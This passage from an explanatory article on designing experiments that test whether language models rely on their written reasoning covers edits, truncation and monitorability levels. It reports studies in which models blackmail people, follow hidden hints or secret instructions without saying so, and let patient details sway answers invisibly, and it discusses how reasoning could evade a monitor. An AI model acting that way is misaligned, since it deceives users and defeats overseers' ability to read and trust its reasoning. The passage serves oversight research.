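|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

These figures suggest that the model could rarely finish a problem unless the answer was already in the text. Erasing and cutting also remove the stated answer, and that alone could account for much of the loss. This limits what the experiment reveals about the earlier steps.

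A pointer-chasing task allows a sharper prediction. If the experimenter cuts the reasoning for a 32-hop item after hop 28, the model has four hops left from a known word, so its accuracy should be about the same as when it answers four-hop items directly. With eight hops left, its accuracy should likewise match direct answers to eight-hop items. Much higher accuracy would suggest that the model has a shortcut or had already computed hops it hadn't yet written.

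### Change one value and predict the answer

Changing a value is the most informative intervention, because the task's rule predicts exactly which new answer the model should give. Take this loop of 12 words, which the prompt would list as separate links in random order:

```
apple -> chair -> tiger -> cloud -> spoon -> piano ->
river -> wheel -> brick -> onion -> glove -> horse -> apple
```

The experimenter asks the model for the word five hops from "apple", and the model writes one word per line. The experimenter then changes the second word from "tiger" to "wheel", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue.

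| Hop | Original reasoning | Predicted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | chair | chair |
| 2 | tiger | wheel (changed) |
| 3 | cloud | brick |
| 4 | spoon | onion |
| 5 | piano | glove |

If the model answers "glove", it used the changed word. If it answers "piano", it either corrected the change or got the answer some other way. Any other answer means it made a mistake or the change disrupted its reasoning. The designer should report how often each outcome occurs, because a single rate of changed answers would combine the first and last cases.

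Deleting the later lines is essential. If "piano" is still on line 5, the model can copy it from there, whatever line 2 contains.

A stricter version gives the model no chance to write a correction. The experimenter changes line 4 from "spoon" to "onion" and asks for the answer immediately. Only one lookup is left, so the model should be able to answer "glove". Changing line 2 instead would leave three lookups for a single pass, and a wrong answer might only mean that three were too many.

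In a single loop, every change alters the predicted answer. The same is true of the cubing rule modulo 101, but not of a table filled with random links.

Shuffling the tokens is less useful for pointer chasing. If the tokens are "chair", "tiger", "cloud", "spoon" and "piano", in any order, only "piano" links outside the list, so a model could find it by looking up all five words in parallel.

The example has only five hops to keep it short, but a strong model might answer a question of that length without writing out the steps. The real test should use the length chosen from the sweep, with changes at several points along the trail.

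### What models do with changed values

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained to multiply four-digit numbers in writing. They replaced one number in the working, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. In one example, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model's next result changed from 59,451 to 59,471, which is correct for the new carry.

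The final answer matched the prediction in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%. In 1,291 of the failures, the model bypassed the changed number, usually when it was multiplying by 0 or 1 and could write the result without using the digits it had just calculated. Most of the other failures were mistakes in adding or assembling the partial results, which don't show that the model ignored its text. Designers can guard against shortcuts by leaving out steps that are trivial for some values.

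Larger models may ignore a changed value in their written steps if they can work from the question instead. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate results into the answer. In one task, the model traces the variables in a short Python function and then gives the output. Qwen3-235B's answers agreed with its own traces 74% of the time, but after the researchers edited the traces, its answers agreed with the edited versions only 17% of the time.

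The same model did much better on a chemistry-grading task, where it marks six to eight items as true or false and adds up their weights. Its scores agreed with the marks 83% of the time both before and after the edits. Somov and colleagues suggest that models good at code can compute the output from the function itself, whereas the grade depends on combining the marks. This is a good reason to run the direct-answer test first, because a model that can solve the items directly can answer without following an edited step.

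Finding an intermediate result inside the model is weaker evidence of what the calculation depends on than changing a written result. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) trained a probe to read a sub-answer from the model's activations before the model wrote anything. The probe was right 64% of the time, but further tests found that the written reasoning did not use such a value.

### Objections to editing the reasoning

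A model may react to the unfamiliarity of edited reasoning rather than to its content. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied scenarios in which models sometimes blackmail someone. The researchers inserted sentences expressing ideas such as doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or contexts, had little effect. They then had the model generate many continuations from the same point and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the text doesn't matter.

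Models often fail to notice edits to their reasoning, which partly answers the objection. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models' judgments were generally only slightly better than chance, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, they were no better than chance. The models did better at finding a single irrelevant step when told that one was there, identifying it 42.5 to 89.5% of the time on general-knowledge questions. An edit should therefore look like an ordinary step, as "wheel" does in a list of words. However, an edit could affect a model that fails to report it.

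Confusion cannot explain why a model often gives the answer that follows from the changed value. In a table of 200 words, a confused model that guesses at random will give that word about 0.5% of the time. If it gives that word 80% of the time, it is using the changed value.

Accuracy alone is easier to misread. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than planting errors in it. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", and the models then continued in the same confident style. A designer should therefore include a harmless edit as a control. In the pointer task, the control could delete everything after line 2 and leave the remaining text unchanged.

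The designer can also look for mistakes the model makes on its own. If the model writes "wheel" on line 2 unprompted and then answers "glove", the objection about unfamiliar input does not apply.

Models also correct planted errors. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted nine open models with wrong steps, false facts and unrelated text, on problems all of them had already solved. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts. They often expressed doubt right after the interruption and returned to their normal style within about five sentences.

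As with the errors that Jia and Mu planted, such recoveries don't show that the model could have solved the task without writing. The designer should count replies like "Wait, chair leads to tiger" separately or use the version that forces an immediate answer. What a model must check to notice an error also depends on the type of error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plants errors such as "3 + 4 = 6", which a model can recognise as wrong without looking at the question. But it has to check the table to notice that "wheel" is wrong.

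Repetition causes a different problem, because changing one copy of a result leaves the others in place. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first possible answer to a maths problem. More than 90% of the later passages only confirmed the answer the models already had. These passages took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by just 1.4 to 3.5 points. Deleting a sentence may not help either. Macar and colleagues found that models often express the same idea again later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer returned.

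For a synthetic task, a fixed format of one line per step avoids most of the repetition, and deleting everything after the edit removes the rest. The edit also has to come before the model can already produce the answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) calls this the commitment point:

commitment point = the earliest step after which a forced answer is correct.

On a question with four options, a lucky guess will put this point at the first step a quarter of the time. Bürger and colleagues use a safer definition, the earliest point after which the forced answer no longer changes. If a model can do two hops in one pass, it should reach this commitment point after the third of five hops. In a 32-hop task, a commitment point at hop 10 would strongly suggest a shortcut.

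### What a passed test permits

The designer can conclude that this model solves these items by using the values it writes if accuracy falls to the guessing baseline both when the model answers directly and when its reasoning is erased, and if changing the written values usually leads to the predicted answers. Other influences on the answer may still be missing from the text.

Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity to make this gap clear. The levels depend on the monitored property, which is whatever a reader of the reasoning wants to detect. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient, and the reader wants to know whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

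| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need written reasoning to reach its answer | The case is easy enough to diagnose directly |
| 1 | The model needs written reasoning to reach its answer | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account in one pass afterwards |
| 2 | The model cannot process the property separately from that reasoning | Age slightly biases many of the written steps |
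| 3.m | Processing the property takes at least m forward passes in a row, devoted mainly to it | The model has to reason about age at length |

Each level also meets the conditions of the levels above it in the table. The researchers' limit of 0.01 on the probability of a direct answer applies at Level 1. They measured this probability by prefilling "The final answer is:".

They then tested Qwen3-8B on a set of thyroid cases with ten possible diagnoses and 22 details per patient. They removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's reasoning many times with and without it. If p1 is the share of correct diagnoses with the detail and p0 the share without it, then the detail must have influenced at least

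(p1 − p0) / p1

of the correct diagnoses. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the minimum is 20%.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses for which the model needed written reasoning, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Both figures are averages over only the cases in which the detail raised accuracy by more than eight points. The written reasoning almost never used either detail as a reason. Models often repeat all the patient's details at the start, but the researchers did not count this. Rationalisation can't explain the omission, because these cases all met the condition for Level 1.

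The model might have taken the patient's sex into account only at the end, in a single pass. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex. At the point where the model had settled on an answer, they added the missing detail to the prompt, kept the reasoning's internal state fixed, and forced an answer. Adding the detail this late produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the reasoning, even though a reader could not see it there, which puts both failures at Level 2.

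Macar and colleagues found a similarly gradual influence when they gave a model hints that favoured wrong answers. The model's reasoning didn't mention the hints. They copied this reasoning into a prompt without a hint, and the more of it they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any single sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint.

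### Put the property on the serial path

A task designer should make sure that the property they want to monitor in the text is part of the serial path, the series of dependent steps too long for one forward pass. Adding a long calculation to the task is not enough if the model can handle that property separately.

Suppose researchers want to test whether a reader can catch a model that follows a secret instruction. In a weak design, the model follows a 32-hop trail with a plainly worded instruction to report the second-to-last word instead of the last. The model has to write out the trail, but it can apply the instruction in its final pass without mentioning it. In a better design, the word at the end of the trail determines the instruction, so the model has to work through the trail to learn what to do. The designer can check this by changing one word on the trail, which should make the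 model follow a different instruction.

The better design aims for Level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that written reasoning becomes monitorable at this level when m is large enough, but they tested only the lower levels, on harmless tasks and with models of at most 31 billion parameters. They think earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, in which monitoring worked almost perfectly, very likely reached Level 3.m, although nobody measured the level. Their hypothesis excludes models whose training penalised revealing reasoning, models that can control what they write while reasoning, and models whose reasoning is illegible. Even at Level 3.m, a model could spend many passes on the property while writing about something else.
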